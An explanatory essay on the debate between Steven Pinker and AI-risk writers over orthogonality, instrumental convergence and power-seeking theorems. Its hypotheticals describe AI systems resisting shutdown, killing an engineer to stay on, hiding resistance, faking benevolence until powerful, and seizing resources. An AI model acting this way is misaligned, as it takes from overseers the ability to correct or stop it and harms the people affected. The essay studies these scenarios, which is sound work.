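# Steven Pinker and the AI-risk writers on intelligence, goals and the drive for power

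## What did each side claim, and where did they agree?

Steven Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who studies vision, language and social relations and has written popular books on the mind and human progress. Between 2014 and 2022 he argued, in essays, a book and public debates, that people who fear an artificial intelligence (AI) takeover mistake the drive to dominate, a product of human evolution, for a feature of intelligence. His opponents, the AI-risk writers, argue that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Four of them did the most to shape the dispute. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, published two papers in 2008 on the tendencies he expected in any advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).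 Stuart Russell teaches computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig.

Much of the dispute depends on the difference between final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps to reach a final goal, as a person may want a driving licence only to take a certain job.

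The AI-risk writers also speak of superintelligence, meaning a machine that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Pinker rejects the concept. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), a post on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, he compares the word to "superpower" in comic books, since anyone can picture Superman but no actual physiology fits the description. His argument about the drive for power does not depend on this objection. He usually grants, for the sake of argument, that someone has built superhumanly intelligent robots, and then asks why they would want to take over.

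### Pinker's argument from evolution

The exchange began on 14 November 2014, when Edge, a website that hosts discussions among scientists, published *The Myth Of AI* (2014) by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier treated recent warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk as a new religious mythology. Edge's editor, John Brockman, mentioned Bostrom's book in his introduction and invited comments of up to 500 words. Pinker sent one, and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI quoted it at length a few days later in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014).

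Pinker starts by defining intelligence as the ability to deploy new means to reach a goal. He argues that the goal comes from somewhere else, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something." So we can know that a machine is very intelligent without knowing what it is trying to do.

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) based this view on the computational theory of mind, which he has defended for most of his career. The theory treats beliefs as a kind of information, thinking as a kind of computation, and motivation as a kind of feedback and control. A later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, explains the account of motivation: a system has a purpose when it acts to close the gap between the present state of the world and a goal state. Thinking and wanting are then different parts of the system, and an engineer could change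 the goal state without changing the reasoning. In a 2022 exchange with Aaronson, Pinker gave the example of a basketball strategy that is smart if the team is trying to win and stupid if it is trying to lose.

Pinker holds that intelligence does not bring a desire for power with it. He thinks so many intelligent humans have that desire because they evolved by natural selection, a process of competition for scarce resources and mates. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he wrote that reasoning in human brains comes "bundled" with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. He traces despots and serial killers to "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". Even among humans, he thinks, the link between intelligence and these goals is loose and varies from person to person. In the 2015 essay, he teased the "techno-prophets" for never considering that AI might develop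 "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

The last step of the argument is that a system people design has not been through that competition, so it need not contain the bundle. *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from *Enlightenment Now* that Popular Science ran in 2018, gives the example of the shmoo, a blobby creature from Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner*. Shmoos use considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for hungry humans, because their final goal is to be eaten. Pinker claims that a designed intelligence could as easily resemble a shmoo as a conquistador.

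Pinker argues throughout against an analogy: humans have domesticated or exterminated less intelligent animals, and technologically advanced societies have enslaved or destroyed others, so a machine smarter than people would treat people the same way. He parodies this argument by imagining that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, swoop down and seize our cattle. The evolutionary reply works well against the analogy. The conquerors in these examples all belong to one species and share its evolutionary history, so the examples cannot separate the effect of intelligence from the effect of inherited drives.

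### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Two years before the Edge discussion, Bostrom, one of the writers most closely identified with the fear of AI, had made much the same complaint as Pinker about projecting human motives onto machines. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) borrows Yudkowsky's example of old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had assumed that a creature with a wholly different evolutionary history would share the desires of human men. Bostrom adds that an alien has at least evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury, rivals or its reputation, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. Pinker draws the same contrast between evolved and designed minds.

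Bostrom turned the point into a general claim, the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating the digits of pi for ever. The name comes from treating intelligence and final goals as axes at right angles (orthogonal) on a graph, where an agent's place on one does not fix its place on the other.

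Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, not wisdom or moral insight. The phrase "more or less any" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complex goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long if it can modify itself. "In principle" marks the thesis as a claim about logical possibility. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not follow that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence.

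The idea goes back to David Hume, who held in the eighteenth century that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act and that some desire is always necessary. Hume's view counters a natural objection to Bostrom, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would come to know what is good and would therefore act well. If Hume is right, knowing what is good would not make the mind act well unless it also had some desire to do so.

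Bostrom does not rest the thesis on Hume's view, however, because many philosophers reject that view. He argues that the thesis could also hold if an agent had a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs about goodness recommend, or if an extremely intelligent agent never formed such beliefs. He also discusses Derek Parfit's imaginary hedonist, who cares about his future pains in the usual way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom leaves that open because the man could still be a superb planner, and planning ability is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do.

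### Pinker endorses the thesis

Pinker's 2014 comment already contained the orthogonality thesis in substance, and he later endorsed it by name in a podcast with Russell, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). Early in the conversation, Pinker said that what you want and how to get it are "two logically independent questions". He explained Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions in the same way, as meaning that reasoning cannot supply the goals it serves. Later he called the orthogonality thesis "a fancy-schmancy way of referring to Hume's distinction". In Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), he repeated the point without the label. He wrote that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent ("Hume and all that") and that someone or something has to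 build it into the system from outside. He credited natural selection with building in human goals, which he listed as comfort, pleasure, reputation, curiosity, power, status and the well-being of loved ones.

In a discussion of the 2022 debate on the forum LessWrong, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, one commenter wondered whether Pinker had simply never read about the orthogonality thesis. Pinker had discussed it by name with Russell two years earlier.

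Russell agreed with Pinker about the dominance drive, telling him that he knew of no serious thinker concerned with existential risk who thought a will to dominance was the problem. So the two sides agreed on whether intelligence fixes an agent's goals and whether it brings a lust for power. But in the podcast Pinker also called a machine that relentlessly pursued a single goal "self-evidently unintelligent". That fits poorly with his endorsement, since having a single goal doesn't rule out intelligence on Bostrom's definition.

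Pinker added to Hume in 2020, saying that reasoning does not supply moral goals by itself but that little else is needed to reach them. Once an agent cares about persuading others and its interests depend on how they treat it, he argued, it cannot expect them to accept that only its own interests count, because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you". It has to grant others whatever it demands for itself, which leads to something like the Golden Rule.

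Bostrom's paper gives some support to Pinker's argument for impartiality. An agent that wants partners to trust it may have reason to make keeping its commitments a final goal, provided the partners can check that it has done so. But Pinker's argument applies only to an agent that needs other people. Bostrom considers a machine that wants only to calculate digits of pi. It cooperates with humans as long as that yields more digits, and loses its reason to cooperate once it can expect more digits from destroying humanity. Pinker's argument is therefore reassuring mainly about machines that depend on us, while the AI-risk writers worry about a machine powerful enough not to.

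### What each side took from the shared premise

Pinker and Bostrom both treat intelligence and goals as independent. Pinker concludes that smart machines need not want power, while Bostrom concludes that they need not be kind. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence will have the values people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity, concern for others, humility and indifference to material wealth. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a philosophy blog's commentary on his book, says that we like to think wisdom and benevolence come with intelligence, but that we have no guarantee they do if intelligence is only skilled means-end reasoning.

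These conclusions are compatible. Pinker is correcting people who expect a highly intelligent agent to want to dominate others, and Bostrom is correcting people who expect it to be wise and benevolent. Each claims only that intelligence need not bring the expected trait, so one possible counterexample is enough to support him. Pinker's is the shmoo, which is clever but has no wish to dominate, and Bostrom's is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate pi.

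Neither conclusion establishes what goals the first very capable machines will have. The orthogonality thesis covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how probable each one is. Most conceivable goals have nothing to do with human welfare, but that doesn't help predict the machines' goals either, because engineers don't choose goals at random.

*General Purpose Intelligence*, a 2013 paper by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, goes somewhat beyond logical possibility. Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they might build directly or indirectly. If he is right, people could actually make the odd combinations,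 though this leaves open which ones they will make.

Pinker and Bostrom both make claims about likelihood that need support from outside the thesis. Pinker makes his when he says that a designed system could "just as easily" think like a shmoo, and he bases it on the habits of engineers. In the 2015 essay, he expects roboticists to build in safeguards with the same common sense that went into food processors and table saws, and he sees no reason for them to install an appetite for power. He allows that a malevolent person might build destructive robots on purpose, but thinks it improbable because the plotter would have to recruit a loyal and competent team and escape detection.

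Bostrom points out that a machine that copies a human brain in detail might inherit human motives, including a drive for dominance, along with human abilities. Pinker does not discuss this exception to his contrast between designed and evolved minds. Language models fall somewhere between design and inheritance because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so the contrast applies less clearly to them than to a robot whose goals an engineer has written out.

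Bostrom's claim about likelihood is that a machine that values only the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one with human values. This was a reasonable guess in 2012, because a rule for computing pi takes a few lines of code and nobody has written down everything that people care about. The guess is weaker for systems that learn a great deal about human values from text, although by the orthogonality thesis, such a system could know what people value without wanting it.

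### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser answered Pinker on 18 November 2014, four days after the Edge discussion opened. He wrote that he was glad Pinker accepted what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. He also agreed that expecting superhuman AIs to be megalomaniac despots would be anthropomorphism, and said that MIRI and Bostrom's institute had never argued that they would be.

The AI-risk writers worried that seizing control of the world would help a superhuman AI achieve nearly any goal. A machine that wanted only to calculate more digits of pi would do best by turning all available resources into computers and removing anything that might interrupt the calculation, including humans. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Omohundro had argued for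 a version of it in 2008, and it was the second of the two theses in Bostrom's 2012 paper. Pinker's evolutionary argument does not refute this claim, because it concerns where final goals come from, and a machine that inherited no desire for power could still find power useful for achieving its goal.

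## Would a machine with no desire for power still seek it?

Muehlhauser's reply rested on an argument Omohundro had made seven years earlier in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), that a machine with a harmless goal could still do a great deal of harm. The paper describes several "drives", his term for tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. The machine will model its own workings and improve itself. It will turn its goals into an explicit utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how desirable it is, and guard that function against tampering. It will also protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

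Omohundro (2009) explained the reasoning with a chess robot in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk about the paper, and worked through the example in more detail in a later post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013). Suppose the robot's utility function counts only games won against good players, and the robot picks whichever action it predicts will lead to the most wins. If someone unplugs it, it wins no more games, so that future scores very low and almost any action that prevents it scores higher. If the robot expects an engineer to keep trying to unplug it, killing the engineer scores higher still, because that would end the attempts and the utility function has no penalty for murder.

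The robot would apply the same calculation to its goals and resources, even if it didn't fear death or enjoy being rich. An engineer who wanted it to play checkers as well would have to change its utility function. The robot would judge that change by its current function, foresee that it would play less chess, and resist. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

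Omohundro limits his claim to powerful systems with at least some ability to predict the effects of their actions and reason about them. He expects such systems to become more consistent over time, because inconsistency wastes resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend everything they have travelling in circles. He also allows exceptions to his claim that machines tend to protect their goals. A machine might delete part of a utility function that takes up too much storage, or add a desire for revenge to deter attackers. Because a drive is only a tendency, he thinks designers can counter it by building in cooperative goals, with laws and enforcement as a further check.

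### Bostrom's conditions

Bostrom adopted the idea in 2012 but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge. He pointed out that filing a tax return helps people achieve many of their goals by keeping them out of trouble, yet nobody would say that humans have a drive to file taxes.

Bostrom named five convergent instrumental goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He spent much of the paper on exceptions to them.

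An agent has a reason to survive if its final goal concerns the future and its presence then would help achieve that goal. Software that can copy itself may put little value on the survival of any one copy. Bostrom thinks that keeping its goals intact matters more to such an agent than survival, because a future self with different goals would stop working towards the present ones. Even so, an agent might change its goals to please others who care what it wants, or because it has a final goal about what kind of agent to be. More intelligence isn't always worth having either. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

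Bostrom's case for resource acquisition depends heavily on what technology an agent has and whether it has rivals. A machine that could build self-replicating space probes could collect the resources of many solar systems after a single launch, so even a small benefit would justify the effort. Without such technology, an agent may often find that gathering more isn't worth the effort, and the same may hold for an agent that competes with others as powerful as itself. His strongest conclusion, that an agent would acquire resources without limit, therefore applies to a superintelligence with no serious opposition, and much less to a moderately capable machine in a world full of people and other machines.

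### Coffee and the off switch

In Russell's version of the argument, a robot's only task is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is dead. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes him as saying that a sufficiently capable system will seek survival and resources "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task".

Russell had to defend the example in September 2019. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had published an opinion piece in Scientific American arguing, much as Pinker does, that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. When LeCun shared it on Facebook, Russell answered with a toy model. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, there is some chance that a human will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However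 small the chance, the best plan includes pressing the button. If the human would interrupt one trip in a hundred, pressing it raises the robot's success rate from 99 to 100 per cent, and the reward includes no penalty for doing so.

LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought that only very foolish engineers would leave out safeguards, and that engineers could correct the robot's objective when problems appeared. If a robot did go rogue, he argued, a second machine built solely to stop it would win if it had similar computing resources. Zador questioned whether attacking humans was the best plan, since humans retaliate. He added that a robot too powerful for retaliation to matter could protect its switch in other ways, such as with an impenetrable force field. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the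 outcomes he wants to prevent.

Russell's model shows that self-protection can follow from an ordinary task without any emotion. It tells us little about how often this would happen, because he assumed that pressing the button had no downside and always worked. Zador's point about retaliation is a good one against weak robots, but it applies less as the robot gets stronger. LeCun's point about the delivered coffee is also reasonable, although Bostrom had described a complication. A machine whose goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as its goals gave it no reason to stop.

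LeCun also argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones, because if they didn't, solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. But an orangutan gains little from dominating other orangutans and has no technology for turning extra territory into whatever else it wants, so we would already expect from Bostrom's conditions that it would seek only a modest amount of power. Orangutans do show that a fairly intelligent creature can live without seeking much power.

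Alexander Turner, a researcher then trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically, later complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that both sides had been confused. He thought they should have specified an environment and a set of beliefs about the machine's likely objectives, then debated how probable it was that seeking power would be optimal.

### Pinker's phone, bee and buyer

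Pinker answered the argument in his 2020 conversation with Russell for the Future of Life Institute. He said it was fallacious to claim that any intelligent system must maximise its own survival "at all costs" because it can't achieve its goal if it doesn't exist. He pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee will sting someone even though this kills it, because evolution programmed it to serve the colony. He added that people wouldn't buy a phone that whined and refused orders as its battery ran down.

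The phone is a poor test of Omohundro's argument, which covers only machines that predict what will happen and choose their actions accordingly. The phone does neither when it falls in the toilet. Designers can also make simple machines protect themselves when that is useful. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, returns to its dock when its battery runs low because it can't clean with a flat battery. In that case the engineers did the means-end reasoning, whereas the worry is about machines that do it themselves.

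Omohundro and Bostrom both treat survival as a means, which an agent should give up when its death would serve its goal better. A machine computing digits of pi, for example, would accept destruction if a faster copy were taking over. The bee is a counterexample to the claim that intelligent systems must put survival above everything else, which neither of them made. It also offers little reassurance, because it dies attacking something that threatened the hive. An agent that puts no value on its own life can still be dangerous to anyone who gets in the way of what it does value.

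The remark about buyers is his best argument. He accepts that a planning machine might have a reason to resist its owner, but expects customers to reject any machine that does. People like a vacuum cleaner that recharges itself and would return one that fought them over the plug, so companies have a strong incentive to build only the first kind. The argument works well for resistance that people can see, but less well if the machine can foresee being returned. A capable planner with a reason to avoid shutdown has the same reason to hide its resistance until its owners can no longer do much about it.

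Russell replied that a very powerful optimiser with any finite list of goals would try to gain computing power and other resources, a point he credited to Omohundro. Engineers could add a rule against spending money, and then other rules, but he thought the problem would return with whatever they left out.

### Is human greed a case of convergence?

Pinker's evolutionary explanation of greed lends some support to the AI-risk writers' argument. Natural selection favoured a desire for resources because food, territory and allies were useful for almost any way of staying alive and raising children. On this view, greed began as a case of instrumental convergence. Selection led our ancestors to seek resources, as planning leads Omohundro's robot to seek them. People then came to want these resources for their own sake.

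Human greed is weak evidence about how much a machine would want. Bostrom attributes a great deal of human accumulation to the pursuit of status, mates, friends and influence, and a machine outside human society might have no use for any of these. But he warns against concluding that it would be content with a modest amount. With good enough technology, it could turn matter and energy into faster computers, backup systems or defences, which would serve nearly any goal. Pinker is probably right that competition made the human appetite as strong as it is, but resources would be useful even to a machine without that history.

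The evolutionary story also suggests how a designed machine could come to want power as a final goal. If engineers repeatedly reward a learning system for behaviour that involves gathering resources, the system might come to value the resources themselves, as humans did. Pinker's contrast between evolution and design doesn't rule this out, because training by reward can shape a system's goals much as natural selection shaped human goals.

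### The power-seeking theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give the argument a mathematical form. They cite Pinker's conversation with Russell and LeCun and Zador's article when they raise the possibility that people fear power-seeking only because they think of AI as human. They use the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward over time. They keep the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and ask which actions are optimal for most of the possible reward functions.

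Suppose a machine can accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and then pick one of three others. Suppose also that the values of the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is the better choice with probability 1/4 and staying on with probability 3/4. If staying on left 999 outcomes open, it would be the better choice 99.9 per cent of the time. The machine attaches no special value to being on, but staying on is usually better because it leaves more outcomes to choose from.

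The proof works without random draws. Four fixed values, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 different orders. Shutdown receives the 10 in 6 of them, so staying on is better in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that when one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller, provided the two sets don't overlap with the agent's remaining options. They illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but removing its scoring. Running into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes within reach, so most reward functions favour staying alive even though few of them resemble the real score.

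"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by the average value of the best outcome an agent can reach. If each outcome's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent with one available outcome has a power of 0.5, and an agent that can choose between two has a power of 0.67. The path to more power isn't always the better one. In one of the paper's environments, one path leads to a position with a power of 0.75 and the other to a position with a power of 0.67, yet the first path is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn goals.

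Turner and colleagues' main result on shutdown applies to agents that care about average reward over the very long run. An agent that cares only about the next step has no general tendency to keep its options open. The theorems also assume that the agent can fully observe a finite environment and that its policy is exactly optimal, which is rarely true of real systems. Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that superintelligent machines will seek power, and that they don't yet know when seeking it would mean taking power away from others. The second point matters because keeping one's options open is often harmless.

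Later work relaxed the assumption of perfect optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to a wide range of decision procedures that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their parameters, such as the reward function. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained systems and predicts that they will tend to seek power under most reward functions, insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. Whether a given system does so is an empirical question.

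### Goals that nobody draws at random

All these results count possible goals, but engineers don't choose goals at random. Someone who trains a machine to deliver milk is more likely to get a machine with that goal than one with an arbitrary goal. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

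In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow calls the objection from training fair but sets it aside to ask how much follows even if the goals are random. He imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia, draws her desires at random without favouring any possible world over another, and asks what she would rationally choose. In any single decision, she is equally likely to prefer either of two options. Across larger sets of options and sequences of choices, he finds that she is biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards options that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

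Much of the apparent conflict with the three-in-four result comes from what happens after the machine stays on. If chance then selects one of the three outcomes, staying on is worth the average of their values, and for a symmetric distribution that average beats the value of shutdown only half the time. The figure rises to three-quarters when the machine can pick the best of the three. So the tendency to stay on comes from being able to choose among outcomes later, which fits Gallow's third bias. He also notes that Turner and colleagues leave out desires about the route to an outcome. A machine that loves calculating pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to seize more computers.

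Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing, a distinction the informal arguments often blur. He would find a billion dollars helpful but doesn't try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Likewise, if Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, acquiring advanced technology first would delay the delivery.

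Gallow's argument weakens the claim that almost any goal leads to a grab for resources. It is less reassuring about the goals people are likely to give machines, because those goals aren't random and could make a machine either more or less likely to resist shutdown. Companies want machines that carry out long projects, and shutdown would interrupt a long project, though not an arbitrary desire about the state of the universe. Companies also want machines that stop when told to, and can try to make stopping part of the goal. Goals drawn at random reflect neither of these pressures, so neither the theorem nor Gallow's reply gives a probability that real systems will seek power.

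Other philosophers question parts of the argument that Gallow accepts. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that when an agent drops a goal, it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. They may be right about what counts as irrational, but an agent that still has a goal can foresee losing it and prefer to prevent that. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that Bostrom never explains what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing philosophical accounts of promotion would support his conclusion.

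### Reading self-preservation in language models

This debate is harder to apply to large language models, because nobody writes out their goals. Suppose a model is working through a list of tasks and disables the program that is about to shut it down. It may have done so to finish the list, as Omohundro would predict. It may have been told both to complete the tasks and to permit the shutdown, and wrongly given priority to the first instruction. Or it may be imitating human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive and fictional computers resisting shutdown.

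An experimenter can partly separate these explanations by changing the set-up. If the behaviour is a means to the task, it should become rarer when the shutdown comes after the last task or when another copy will finish the work. If the model is confused about its instructions, telling it unambiguously that the shutdown takes priority should stop the behaviour. If the model is imitating, the behaviour might continue even when the shutdown doesn't interfere with the task, and become more common when the situation resembles a familiar story. In that case Pinker would be right that the motive came from humans and not from intelligence, but the model would have acquired it without any engineer deciding to put it there.

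## Would an intelligent machine pursue a badly chosen goal?

People might welcome a machine with a good goal gathering resources, so the AI-risk writers also had to explain how a machine could end up with a bad goal. In most of their examples, nobody intends any harm. In a draft of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", later a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky (2006) argued that a machine could destroy people simply because its goal gave it no reason to spare them. In his best-known line, the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

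In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues allow that a machine might be malevolent. They think it more likely that designers would choose a goal that looked safe and was easy to program, but that a powerful machine would best achieve by taking the resources that keep people alive. Such a goal is misaligned, meaning that pursuing it leads to results people do not want.

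### Paperclips and smiling faces

In 2003 Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The machine does exactly what its designers specified, and people die because its goal gives no value to anything except paperclips. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Russell told Pinker that Bostrom doesn't consider this one of the likelier ways for humanity to end. Russell described it as a thought experiment about how badly people judge the consequences of goals that sound innocuous.

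The smiling faces illustrate a different mistake, in which the machine ends up with a goal its designers didn't intend. Yudkowsky was criticising the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had proposed in 2001 that machines should have human happiness as their goal and recognise it from faces, voices and body language. Suppose engineers train a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, and a superintelligence then tries to produce whatever the network classes as a smile. A microscopic picture of a smiley face might count as much as a smiling person and would be far easier to make, so the machine might fill the galaxy with them. The training photographs fit both "happy people" and "things shaped like a smile". None of them shows a microscopic smiley face, so the network can't learn from them to exclude one.

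Hibbard replied that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than people do, and that tiny pictures would not fool it. He accused Yudkowsky of making contradictory assumptions. Pinker later made a broader version of this objection.

### Why Pinker thinks the scenarios refute themselves

In the extract from *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science, Pinker lists several of these stories. A machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. Another, told to make people happy, puts everyone on a dopamine drip or rewires their brains so they are happiest sitting in jars. He calls the stories "self-refuting" because each depends on two premises he finds absurd.

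One premise is that the designers would be gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing how it works. The other is that the machine would be brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet too stupid to understand what people had asked for. Pinker argues that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "*is* intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install. He says the same of the ability to work out what a speaker means in context, and writes that a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it only in a television comedy.

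In 2020 Pinker added that even unintelligent products serve more than one goal. Car designers want a car to go fast, but they also give it brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He expects engineers to develop AI in the same way, building it step by step to meet many conditions, testing it before use and adjusting it afterwards.

The AI-risk writers have to answer both parts of this argument. If the machine reliably does what people meant, careless designers matter much less, and if the designers keep untested machines away from anything important, a misunderstanding does limited damage.

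The car shows how engineers come to balance several goals, but also how long that can take. Catalytic converters became common only in the 1970s, after decades of smog. Drivers and governments could fix the lack of converters because the cars did nothing to stop them.

### Understanding without caring

Knowing what people meant is different from wanting to do it. A superintelligence that valued smile-shaped objects could know that its designers had wanted happy people. It would use that knowledge to predict when they would try to interfere, but the knowledge would not change what it valued. This follows from the orthogonality thesis, which Pinker accepts.

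In *How the Mind Works* (1997), Pinker explained that natural selection shaped human desires by favouring those that helped our ancestors reproduce. He then said that he had chosen not to have children and that his genes could go jump in the lake. He understands what natural selection favoured but doesn't treat it as an instruction.

The strength of this reply to Pinker depends on how the machine gets its goal. Yudkowsky imagined engineers setting the goal while the system was still too crude to understand them, so its later understanding came too late to change the goal. Engineers might instead build a machine whose goal is to carry out requests as the speaker means them. Better understanding would then make the machine safer, as Pinker expects. The difficulty would be giving the machine that goal rather than a similar one, such as winning the approval of whoever checks its work.

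Part of the quarrel was about the word "intelligent". Russell complained in 2020 that Pinker was using it to mean "behaves as we would wish", in which case no intelligent machine could be a problem. He preferred to talk about a "superoptimizer", a very powerful system that searches for the actions that score highest on some measure. Yet in a 2015 essay for Edge, Russell had written much as Pinker does. A machine might invent incredible technologies while turning the universe into paperclips, he wrote, "but its decisions are still just plain dumb." He even thought it wrong to excuse the machine by blaming its goal, since we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as how to get it.

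So both men would call the paperclip machine's decisions stupid, but Russell argues that a machine can be stupid in this way and still be extremely good at making paperclips.

### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

Pinker also objected that the scare stories all involve a machine with a single goal. Russell called the distinction between one goal and many "a complete red herring". A machine with several goals must be able to choose between them when they conflict, so it needs some way of ranking possible futures. The danger comes from whatever the ranking omits. In his comment on the 2014 Edge discussion, Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of many variables, with an objective that depends on only some of them, will often push the rest to extreme values.

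Suppose a machine has ten units of river water to share between crops and a town, and its score is the amount the crops receive. It gives the crops all ten units because each unit sent to the town would lower the score by one, not because it is hostile to the town.

The engineers notice and add the town to the objective. They also want each extra unit to count for less than the one before, so they make the score the square root of the crops' water plus the square root of the town's. The best plan now gives five units to each, which scores about 4.47. But the river also feeds a wetland that the engineers left out of the objective. Leaving one unit for the wetland and splitting the other nine equally would reduce the score to about 4.24, so the wetland gets nothing and dries up. This happens even though the machine has balanced two conflicting goals perfectly, which is what Pinker asks of an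 intelligent system.

Russell said "often", and the result depends on the details. A cap can prevent it. If the crops can use only five units and the town only three, the last two add nothing to the score, so the machine has no reason to take them unless it might need a reserve in a drought.

With diminishing returns alone, the machine still takes all ten units of water, because even the tenth adds something to its score. Diminishing returns can save the wetland if pumping also loses the machine points. If it loses 0.25 points per unit, it does best by taking four units for the crops and four for the town, which leaves two in the river. This protection weakens as the machine gets better at its job, and once it pumps efficiently enough to lose less than about 0.22 points per unit, it takes all ten.

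A weak optimiser may also do little harm. If it only compares a few plans that people have used before, it will probably leave the wetland about as much water as people did. If the wetland filters the town's drinking water, a machine with this information will protect the wetland for the town's sake.

Engineers could add the wetland to the list, but Russell doubts that they could ever finish it. He said that an objective with a thousand terms might leave out another million. Existing lists of human values cover matters that people argue about, such as whether to spend money on schools or hospitals. None includes the colour of the sky, although many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

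Pinker replied that engineers should build tools that solve specific problems, rather than a system with a general ranking of futures and the power to pursue it by any means. This would help a great deal, because a machine that controls one sluice gate can only harm what depends on that gate, but it works only as long as people prefer narrow tools to general ones.

He also wanted engineers to "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control over anything. Russell agreed that they should, but doubted that testing would give much confidence. Intel ran billions of examples on its Pentium chip and still missed an arithmetic fault, and a test of a very powerful machine would have to cover all the ways it could use the world to reach its objective. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues add that a weak machine with a misaligned goal might do best by faking benevolence until it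 was powerful.

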